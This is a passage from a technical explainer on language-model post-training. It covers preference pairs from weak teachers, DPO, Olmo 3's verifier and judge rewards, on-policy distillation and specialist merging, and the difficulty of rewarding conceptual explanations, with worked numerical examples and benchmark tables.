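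| Prefer one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model down towards the examples. Preference training taught it that more headings are better, and it came to use far more than either answer in the pair, until nearly every word was a heading. Training on the contrast between two answers can therefore take a student past its teachers, but the contrast doesn't indicate how far the student should go.

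The same thing could happen with the schools question. Suppose the student already explains luck and selection fairly well. The chosen answer is clumsy, "some schools just had a bad year", and the rejected answer is the story about pressure. Copying the clumsy answer would make the student's writing worse. When the student trains on the pair instead, much of what the two answers share cancels out, leaving the preference for luck over pressure as the cause.

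### The loss behind the pairs

Both teams trained on their pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt *x*, call the chosen answer *c* and the rejected one *r*. Let *p* be the student's probability for an answer and *p*₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the student made before this stage. Define how much more probable each answer has become, per token:

*g*(*c*) = (1/length of *c*) × log [*p*(*c* | *x*) / *p*₀(*c* | *x*)]

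and likewise *g*(*r*). Olmo's version of DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [*g*(*c*) − *g*(*r*)]), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

At the start, the student equals its frozen copy, so both *g* values are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises *g*(*c*) to 0.02 and lowers *g*(*r*) to −0.06, the difference is 0.08. With Olmo's β of 5, σ(5 × 0.08) is 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ, so pairs the student already separates well have less effect.

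The loss depends only on the gap. It would be the same if the chosen answer had become less probable, with *g*(*c*) at −0.02, as long as the rejected one had fallen to −0.10. Geng and colleagues saw this when they trained an 8B student on pairs of answers, one from a 72-billion-parameter model and the other from a 32B or 14B model. Both kinds of answer became less probable and the student got worse, perhaps because it was unlearning good behaviour. Pairing a strong model with a very weak one makes this less likely.

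### Why two weak teachers can be enough

In their larger experiment, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3 as the baseline. Its preference data includes several models' answers to each of 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the answers to pick a better and a worse one for each prompt, and the scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, always marked as better, with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, always marked as worse.

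| Model | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected answers) | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen answers) | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| + Tülu 3's preference data | 63.0 |
| + 3B answers over 1.5B answers | 63.4 |

Model size is a rough guide to answer quality, but it matched GPT-4o's judgement of which answer was better on 80.5 per cent of the pairs. A wider quality gap between the two answers helped until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the benefit levelled off.

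Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for a simple linear classifier. Picture the perfect classifier, the student and the two teachers as arrows from one point, in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the perfect one:

accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

The arrow for a teacher with 70 per cent accuracy is 54° from the right direction, and the arrow for one with 60 per cent accuracy is 72° from it. If each arrow has length 1, their components in the right direction are cos 54° = 0.59 and cos 72° = 0.31. Preference training moves the student along the first arrow minus the second, so each step includes 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 in the right direction. Each step also includes the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these usually lie nearly at right angles to the student's errors and seldom make them worse. With more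 than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers would improve a student that is already 80 per cent accurate.

The proof assumes that the teacher models are drawn at random, but real language models learn from much the same text and can share a popular misconception. If Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B both attributed the schools' improvement to pressure on schoolteachers, training on their pair of answers would teach the student model nothing about the cause. It might even teach the student to give the wrong explanation more fluently, as the larger model does.

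For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 built 200,000 preference pairs for the 32B model and used 150,000 for the 7B, without grading them. It filtered only the chosen answers for names and unsuitable topics, since the rejected answers just have to be worse. It trained on the pairs once, because too much preference training harms the model. In tests for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, the chat score stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

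Large models also tend to write longer answers, so a student can learn that longer is better. The team therefore limited the length difference between the two answers in each chat pair for Instruct to 100 tokens. This lowered the maths scores, but people reading the answers almost always preferred the more concise model. After reinforcement learning, the concise model also did better on benchmarks than the wordier one.

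### Three verifiers and a judge

The last stage rewards the model for what it writes itself. The Dolci set for this stage has 104,869 prompts:

| Domain | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | 1 if the result equals the answer key, otherwise 0 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 1 if the answer meets every condition, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Based on tests: all or nothing, or the share passed |
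| Chat | 21,387 | A judge model's score between 0 and 1 |

For code, the team tried both kinds of reward. In every domain, the model writes eight complete answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. Each rollout's training signal, called its advantage, is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. If five rollouts on the bookshelf question reach the correct answer of 120, the average is 0.625. The five right ones get +0.375, which makes their tokens more probable, and the three wrong ones get −0.625. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the software skips the group. Before training, Ai2 also removed prompts that the 7B model already answered correctly more than 62.5 per cent of the time, so it would have removed the bookshelf question if six of the eight answers had been right.

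Chat has no verifier, so Qwen3-32B acts as the judge, with its own reasoning trace switched off. It works in two ways:

- **With a reference answer.** The judge sees the conversation, the new answer and a reference. The published instructions ask it to compare the two, and also to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and whether the answer follows the user's instructions. Any valid variation on the reference can get full marks. The judge writes a short explanation, then a score.
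- **Without a reference answer.** The judge scores the quality of the answer on its own.

Ai2 describes both scores as running from 0 to 1, but the published instructions, which are for the first case, specify a score from 1 to 10. Some later step must convert it.

The chat prompts come in equal parts from college exam questions with expert answers, Tülu 3's SFT data, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4.1 rewrote the Tülu 3 prompts for clarity, then extracted reference answers from the data. Ai2 describes no reference answers for the WildChat prompts, so the judge presumably scores responses to them without one.

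A reference would help with the schools question, because the judge could compare the pressure answer against it and detect that the causes differ. Without one, the judge has to detect unaided that the answer omits regression to the mean, and judges often miss such omissions. Using a reference also means the student still learns from a teacher. Models wrote much of Tülu 3's data, so the student is rewarded partly for agreeing with an earlier model's answer, though it can use its own wording.

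Qwen3-32B wrote the answers that the student learned to prefer in the second stage, and it also grades the student in the third. Because models are biased towards their own writing, the grades may partly reflect how much the student's style has come to resemble Qwen3-32B's.

### A chat score that rose and fell

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps of reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3.1, it continued the same run to 2,300 steps and stopped because it ran out of computing time, with scores still rising.

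| Test | SFT | DPO | Think 3.0 | Think 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

AIME scores rose at every stage. The IFBench score fell slightly after DPO, then doubled during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the skill IFBench measures. The chat score rose 9.5 points with DPO, then lost the entire gain.

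The gain makes sense because chat prompts made up a large part of the preference data, and Qwen3-32B's answers were better than a tiny model's in most of the ways that readers notice. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because this version of AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

Ai2 notes the later fall but gives no cause. Chance probably doesn't explain it, since repeated runs of AlpacaEval typically differ by about 1.2 points and the score fell by 4.4 and then by 5.1. The balance of rewards probably matters more. For four fifths of the prompts, the reward depends only on things a program can check, and a model that learns to obey conditions such as "use no commas" may write worse prose. When Ai2 trained a 7B model on precise instructions alone, its chat score dropped as its instruction score rose. With the full mix, including the judge, the chat score held up. But the 32B model was also trained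 on the full mix, and its score still fell.

Ai2 also removed a safeguard that many teams use, a penalty based on KL divergence that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without it, the model can learn more freely, but it can also lose abilities that the rewards don't protect. Results on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, support this explanation. The PopQA score also rose with DPO and fell during reinforcement learning. The same happened in both Instruct models and, more mildly, in the 7B Think model. A quirk in how AlpacaEval's judge rates style can't explain this pattern, because PopQA has an answer key.

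Even so, the two judges may favor different answers. The student was trained on Qwen3-32B's scores, while AlpacaEval uses another model as its judge. The 7B Think run shows no obvious conflict, since Qwen's scores rose throughout and AlpacaEval rose from 50.6 to 52.1. But AlpacaEval fell for both Instruct models, from 69.7 to 59.8 at 32B and from 43.3 to 40.9 at 7B. Separating these causes would require repeating the run with the penalty restored, with more chat prompts, or with a different judge.

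Think 3.1's AlpacaEval score could have fallen because its prose became plainer while its reasoning improved. Ai2 published no test that grades the reasoning in explanations, so we can't tell from the table whether Think 3.1 explains things worse than the DPO model.

DPO left the model better prepared for reinforcement learning. In a 7B experiment, the average score on ten tests was 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 when DPO was added between the two. These figures come from single runs.

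### From Tülu 3 to the recipes of 2026

Olmo 3 keeps the three stages of Tülu 3 but changes each one. Its SFT answers include long reasoning traces, the preference pairs for its Think models are built without a judge, and its final stage adds a judge to the verifiers.

The team still used judged pairs for Instruct. It first updated the older method with stronger models and a stronger judge, GPT-4.1. A development model averaged 55.4 with the new pairs and 55.5 with the old ones, probably because all the answers were now so good that the pairs had little contrast. Adding weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Pairs based on model size alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4.

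Ai2 doesn't appear to have released a successor to Olmo 3 Think. Ai2's news from August to November 2026 includes no Olmo 4, although in October it released new software for training much larger models. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November, describes five models of at most 2.7 billion parameters, meant for studying how models learn. The next day, Ai2 published *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, which is about a research agent with 4 billion parameters.

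Other groups have changed the order of the stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. For the largest, the team starts with reinforcement learning, training a separate expert for each of five domains. It then merges the experts' weights into one model, which takes minutes, and finishes with SFT to fill the remaining gaps. For the smallest, on-policy distillation from several teachers replaces the final SFT.

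The new recipes also differ in what they publish. K2-Horizon offers the programs that generate its post-training data, so others can regenerate the data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases its SFT mix, its preference pairs and the larger pool of annotated answers that the pairs come from, so other teams can test different ways of pairing the same answers.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight training stages. SFT is followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, code, instructions and three kinds of agent. The last stage trains for open-ended quality, which has no strict verifier. Because this stage comes last, no later training can undo the gains in chat, as may have happened with Olmo 3, but the chat stage could reduce some of the accuracy gained earlier.

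## On-policy distillation: the teacher scores the student's own writing

A student trained only on a teacher's text gets no practice handling its own mistakes, which build up over a long answer. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but a verifier gives only one score per answer, however long the answer is. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, with the teacher scoring every token.

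### From an answer to an update

One training step runs as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, as it would in normal use.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same prompt and earlier tokens.
3. Each token gets a reward, the difference between the two models' log probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable, in proportion to the reward.

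The updated student then writes new answers. With *q* for the teacher's probability and *p* for the student's, the reward for token *y*ₜ is

*r*ₜ = log *q*(*y*ₜ) − log *p*(*y*ₜ).

Suppose a student answers the bookshelf question by adding 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. The student gave the first plus sign a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the reward is −4.1. Once the whole sum is written out, the student gives "15" a probability of 0.98 and the teacher gives it 0.97, so the reward for the wrong result is only −0.01. The large penalty falls on the step that went wrong, whereas a verifier would mark the whole answer as a failure without locating the mistake.

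Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives a real example using a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student solved it as plain arithmetic. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen teacher gave the largest penalties to tokens that began a misleading line of reasoning. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Similarly, a teacher that can answer the schools question well should penalise the word "pressure" much more heavily than the sentences about school heads and teachers that follow from it.

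Scoring takes little compute because the teacher can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of writing one token at a time. Each token's reward affects only that token. In principle, an early token's reward should also reflect the rewards of the later tokens it leads to, but Thinking Machines found no benefit from including them.

### Forward and reverse KL

The average reward is a KL divergence with its sign flipped. The value of a KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first:

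forward KL = Σₖ *q*(*k*) log [*q*(*k*) / *p*(*k*)]

reverse KL = Σₖ *p*(*k*) log [*p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*)]

SFT on answers sampled from the teacher reduces forward KL, which averages over what the teacher would write. On-policy distillation samples from the student instead, so it usually reduces reverse KL, which averages over what the student would write.

Take a position where only two tokens are possible:

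| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward if the student writes it | −0.59 | +1.61 |

The student writes A nine times out of ten, so its average reward is 0.9 × (−0.59) + 0.1 × 1.61 = −0.37, and the reverse KL is 0.37. Forward KL weights the same two log ratios by the teacher's probabilities, which gives 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51.

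Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. They differ in which imperfect student they favour. Suppose the teacher solves the bookshelf question by filling places from left to right 49.5 per cent of the time, by inserting books into gaps 49.5 per cent of the time, and by a muddle of the two 1 per cent of the time. Compare two students:

| Student | Places | Gaps | Muddle | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
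|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL favours the student that has settled on one good method, while forward KL favours the one that covers both, even though it writes muddled text a third of the time. People call reverse KL mode-seeking because a peak in a distribution is called a mode. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes mode-seeking as exactly what is wanted for passing on a capability.

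On-policy distillation can reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model before and after on-policy distillation. With one attempt per problem, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 4.2 to 12.0 per cent. The two versions were about level at 64 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once fell from 70.0 to 53.3 per cent, or from 21 problems to 16. A loss like this could hurt later reinforcement learning, which needs an occasional right answer to reinforce. But *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a larger model consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

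Mode-seeking also explains why the student usually needs some SFT first. The student gets a reward only for tokens it writes. If it mentions "luck" in one out of 10,000 answers to the schools question, and the teacher would do so in half of its answers, the reward for "luck" is large (+8.5), but the student almost never gets it. Computing the reverse KL over every possible token barely helps, because the formula weights each token by the student's probability. SFT on the teacher's answers can make the student likely enough to write "luck" that on-policy distillation can then raise the probability further.

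Whose text to train on is a separate choice from which KL divergence to reduce. *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, uses forward KL on text written by the student. At each position, it keeps the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the rest together. This combination may work well for teaching facts, because facts transferred much better under forward KL in Tang and Yang's experiments with invented lookup tables.

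Teams also disagree about how many tokens to compare at each position. The method that requires the least computation uses only the token the student wrote. DeepSeek rejected it for *DeepSeek-V4* because its estimates are noisy and often make training unstable. Instead, DeepSeek compares the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To avoid storing all those probabilities, it saves the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputes them from it when needed. Working at a much smaller scale, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that using one token worked about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. Their student and teacher were closely matched, which may have reduced the noise.

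### A tenth of the computing time

The result that drew most attention to the method came from Alibaba's Qwen team. For *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first trained its smaller models on answers from larger ones. The students then wrote their own answers and learned to match the probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. With an 8-billion-parameter student, the team compared this second phase with reinforcement learning from the same starting point:

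| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Teachers' answers, then on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| Teachers' answers, then reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |

Distillation scored higher on both tests with a tenth of the GPU hours. As with DeepSeek's R1 students, the comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. A lab that already has a strong teacher and wants several smaller models does save compute this way.

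Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with public tools. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts 3 examples, after which it scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using roughly 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70 per cent.

They put the saving at 9 to 30 times, but nobody ran the alternative they compared it with. They extended the trend from their SFT runs and estimated that SFT alone would reach 70 per cent after about 2 million examples, more than the 1.2 million in OpenThoughts 3. The size of the saving depends on what they count:

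- **9 times** if the SFT examples already exist and cost nothing. The teacher's scoring counts as a cost of on-policy distillation.
- **18 times** in GPU hours, on the same assumption, because GPUs can do the scoring in parallel. This is also the ratio that results from leaving the scoring out altogether.
- **30 times** if the team has to pay the teacher to write the SFT examples.

All three figures cover only the improvement from 60 to 70 per cent. Both routes need the first 400,000 examples, and including them in Thinking Machines' own numbers reduces the saving to about 3.4 times with free examples and 4.4 times with paid ones. However, the estimate understates the saving by assuming that a 32-billion-parameter model did the scoring. The actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student and gave slightly better results.

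### Merging specialists into one model

Same-sized teachers became common in 2026 because labs had begun using on-policy distillation to combine models trained for different skills. Reinforcement learning on one skill often damages another. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that some training with verifiers shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its maths, while training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions. A lab can avoid this conflict by training a specialist for each skill, but it then has to combine them into one model.

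Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gave the solution its name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. SFT produces one general model.
2. Copies of it go through separate reinforcement learning, for maths, coding, web search and so on.
3. The general model becomes the student. It answers prompts from every domain, and the specialist for that domain scores each answer.

As Hugging Face points out, these teachers are usually no larger than the student. They started as copies of it, and they can teach it because each has had more training in one skill.

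*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare this with other ways of combining three specialists. The last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over the three domains and including two tests not shown.

| Method | Maths (AIME 2026) | Instructions (IFBench) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Improvement kept |
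|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model after SFT | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
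| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |

SFT on the specialists' answers did worst on software, where an attempt can run to 50 turns and mistakes have the most opportunity to accumulate. On-policy distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is modest, amounting on software to eight problems out of 500, with one attempt at each. The student needed only 25,000 to 30,000 samples to match its teachers on instructions and software, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 per domain for mixed reinforcement learning, but each specialist had already used 150,000 to 175,000. The stronger practical argument for distillation is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run affects only one specialist.

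Other labs have adapted the idea. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for its previous model with distillation from more than ten specialists. The Solar Open 2 team merged twelve specialists but sent each prompt to only one teacher, so adding teachers didn't add scoring work. For *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai ran reinforcement learning in stages, then used distillation to recover abilities the model had lost, with checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. NVIDIA merged specialists twice for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and trained some of the second set of teachers from the first merged model. Ma and colleagues also tried a second round, after which the merged model kept 99 per cent of the original specialists' gains, up from 94 per cent.

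Xiaomi's own results on the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash show where merging can fail:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

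The student slightly outscored its teacher on AIME, which would not be expected from imitation alone. By default, Xiaomi also rewards the quality of the whole answer, for example with a verifier's verdict, and this can push the student further. The student's creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, even though the best teacher available for that skill was its own earlier version. Xiaomi doesn't explain the drop, but all the skills share the same parameters, so training on maths and code may have changed the writing too. The later study by Ma and colleagues reports MiMo's results only for tests where the teacher came from reinforcement learning, which leaves out creative writing and BrowseComp.

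### Stronger teachers that don't help

A larger, stronger teacher does not always work better than a same-sized specialist. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6 after it. In a version that compared the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training broke down and the score ended at 0.4. At the start of training, the KL divergence between student and teacher was about five times as large as it had been with the specialist.

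Yet the Qwen team had used the same large model to teach small students. A likely reason for the difference is that Qwen's students had first trained on the larger models' answers, whereas this student had learned its maths from another dataset.

Li and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can fail even between closely related models. Their student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had also distilled from R1, and it scored slightly higher than JustRL. With JustRL as its teacher, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between their scores, but it learned nothing useful from the 7-billion-parameter model.

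In the next experiment, JustRL was the student. When its teacher was its own earlier version, it lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, as expected. It fell to the same level with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher was slightly better than JustRL at maths. Both teachers were DeepSeek models that had learned from R1's answers, and they apparently gave similar probabilities to whatever the student wrote. Because the reward measures agreement with the teacher and not whether the answer is correct, the student moved towards the habits the two teachers shared.

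Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason much like the student and must also have learned something the student hasn't. They measure similarity by overlap, the share of the student's most probable tokens at each position that are also among the teacher's. Overlap rose from about 72 to 91 per cent in successful training but hardly changed in the failed run. A team can measure overlap before training, but it's harder to tell in advance whether a teacher has anything new to teach. In these experiments, the main sign was that the teacher had gone through extra reinforcement learning.

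When averaged over each whole answer, the failed teacher's rewards still ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for JustRL. Li and colleagues suspect that the failed teacher's rewards for individual tokens conflicted and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

The trouble extends beyond Qwen and DeepSeek models. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) reports that the standard method made a Gemma 4 model substantially worse at maths, code and science.

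### Answers that keep growing

A teacher can also lose its advantage over the student when it has to continue a long stretch of the student's text. Li and colleagues had a teacher, JustRL, complete the student's unfinished answers. After 1,000 tokens of the student's writing, the teacher's continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in training, and in the 15,000-token run the instability began at the ends of answers and spread toward the beginning.

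Students often make this worse by writing more as training goes on. Some get stuck in self-correction loops and run out of space before they finish. The problem also appears in self-distillation, where a model given extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), when a small Qwen model trained on 2,048-token samples, its answers grew from about 18,600 to 23,000 tokens and its accuracy fell from 34.0 to 32.7 per cent. With 256-token samples, its answers also grew, but its accuracy rose to 38.1 per cent.

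The reward may encourage this growth. After a confused passage, "wait, let me check" is a reasonable thing to write, so the teacher gives it a fair probability. Each token's reward covers only that token, so it doesn't penalize the student for the thousands of tokens that may follow.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, tried to improve the teacher instead. They gave it the student's unfinished answers and rewarded it for completing them correctly. During distillation, this teacher also wrote short passages inside the student's answers. The student averaged 47.7 per cent on eight maths tests, compared with 39.4 for standard on-policy distillation, and its answers during training were a third shorter. An earlier method that inserted such passages using an ordinary teacher reached 45.4, so the passages probably account for most of the gain.

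### Old answers can beat new ones

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026), Zhao, Fu and colleagues questioned whether the student has to keep writing new answers during training. Before training, they had the student answer every prompt once and the teacher score each answer once. They then trained the student on the stored answers and scores, recomputing only the student's probabilities as it changed.

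They compared this with fresh answers on 17 student-teacher pairs, all trained on maths. Stored answers gave higher average accuracy during training for 14 pairs, though three of those leads were about half a point or less. Overlap predicted the result well. Stored answers did better for all 12 pairs with an overlap of 70 per cent or less, and for two of the other five.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher reached a final score of 39.8 with stored answers and 26.2 with standard on-policy distillation. The 26.2 came from another team's experiment, which allowed much longer answers. When Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same length limit, the stored version still scored 9.5 points higher. It was also up to 11.4 times faster to train.

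Results got worse when Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's stored answers with answers written by the teacher. They argue that training text has to be familiar to both models. The stored answers, which the student wrote early on, are close to what it usually writes and short enough for the teacher to handle. When the two models are poorly matched, fresh answers drift into text that neither handles well. In another experiment that supports this, they took students that had already improved by training on stored answers and switched them to fresh ones. On poorly matched pairs, scores moved towards the level that training on fresh answers from the start would have produced.

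Stored answers did worse when the student was a base model, whose early attempts were too weak to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also found that starting with SFT on the teacher's answers lowered the final score, while Li and colleagues had found that it helped. Li and colleagues trained a base model, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained models that could already follow instructions, which had less to gain from SFT.

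These results don't mean the large labs have made a mistake, because their specialists come from the same checkpoint as the student, so overlap is high. On a pair from Nemotron-Cascade 2 with 89 per cent overlap, training on stored answers and training on fresh ones both gave a score of 74.1, but the stored version took less than a quarter of the training time. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA already used slightly old text. It trained on answers written one update earlier and skipped tokens whose probability had since changed by more than a factor of five.

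### Rewards for sounding like the teacher

Even a well-matched teacher rewards more than good reasoning. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen student answer 1,024 maths questions eight times each, and compared its probabilities with a teacher's. They used fixed rules to group the tokens. The average gap in log probability was 1.23 for style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 for mathematical tokens. Because the gap sets the size of the update, the average style token got an update about 3.5 times as large as the average mathematical token. But mathematical tokens were nearly eight times as common, so their total update was still roughly twice as large.

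Fang and colleagues therefore set the strength of the update by how much the student's own preference for a token had changed since pretraining, rather than by the gap. They kept the update only where the teacher's scores pointed in the same direction. Average scores on six maths tests were 7.8 to 10.4 points higher than with standard on-policy distillation.

The balance between style and substance could be worse for explanations. The rules identified mathematical content by numbers, operators, variables, technical terms and expressions of logic. A sound answer to the schools question contains few of these and depends instead on ordinary words such as "luck" and "partly". A student can earn many small rewards for matching the teacher's phrasing around those words and still get the cause wrong.

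## Why a conceptual explanation is hard to reward directly

On-policy distillation rewards a student for agreeing with its teacher, even where the teacher is wrong. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the quality of the answer, so a student can become better than any available teacher. An answer key supplies that reward for the bookshelf question, but the schools question has only fallible graders. Training on their judgments gradually moves the student towards the kinds of answers they mistakenly approve.

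### One update on the bookshelf question

RLVR gives each rollout an advantage, its reward minus the group's mean, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training. It then changes the student's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ *A*ᵢ Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢₜ).

Here *A*ᵢ is the advantage of rollout *i*, *y*ᵢₜ is its token at position *t*, and ∇ log *p* is the change in parameters that raises that token's log probability fastest. With eight rollouts, the advantages depend on how many are right:

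| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

Reinforcement learning builds on rare successes by giving them more weight than failures. If a student solves a problem once in eight attempts, that success affects its training seven times as strongly as any one of the failures.

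Subtracting the mean also cancels some grading errors. If a grader scored all eight answers 0.2 too high, the mean would rise by 0.2 and the advantages would stay the same. The grader only has to score the answers correctly relative to one another.

Nearly all of this would work for the schools question. The student can write eight explanations, and the software can subtract the mean from any eight scores. The missing part is a scoring method that ranks better explanations above worse ones across thousands of prompts, and keeps doing so as the student's writing changes.

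### What the grader would have to judge

A good answer to the schools question can take many forms. The sound answer quoted earlier uses year groups and colds. Another could describe a class in which every pupil rolls a die ten times, and the pupils with the lowest totals then roll again and mostly do better, although nobody has practised. Both answers express the idea that choosing the lowest scorers partly means choosing the unluckiest, but they have hardly any words in common, so a grader has to understand the text to recognise the idea.

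An answer can also name the right cause and explain it wrongly:

> This is regression to the mean. A school that has had bad luck is due some good luck, so its scores go up.

The "due some luck" account is the gambler's fallacy. The lowest-scoring schools tend to improve because the next year's luck is just average, which is better than what they had, and not because luck makes up for the past. A verifier for the bookshelf question would also accept a bad method, such as multiplying five books by 24 hours. But a question about six books would expose that method, which gives 144 instead of 720, and over thousands of problems bad methods earn less reward. The "due some luck" account makes the right prediction for schools, for the children of very tall parents and for athletes after a record season, so more questions of this kind won't expose it. Somebody who already understands the mistake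 has to write a better question, such as whether an unlucky school will score above its own long-run average next year. The fallacy implies that it will, but it is about as likely to score below.

Experts can judge such answers, but slowly. Rating a single argument for LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments described below, takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models on two hard-to-verify tasks, and their strongest runs used around 100,000 graded answers. At five minutes each, grading that many would take one person about 8,300 hours, or four working years. They therefore used a strong model in place of the expert. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging over many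 grades removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias in the grading.

A single score also carries little information about a long text. Suppose an explanation gets luck and selection right but ends by claiming that the worst schools will soon overtake the average ones. If a grader gives it 0.7 and the group's mean is 0.5, every token gets an advantage of +0.2, including those in the false last sentence. RLVR has the same problem with long solutions, but its rollouts are easy to grade, so it can compare enough of them to identify the bad steps. When answers are harder to grade, there are fewer comparisons to learn from.

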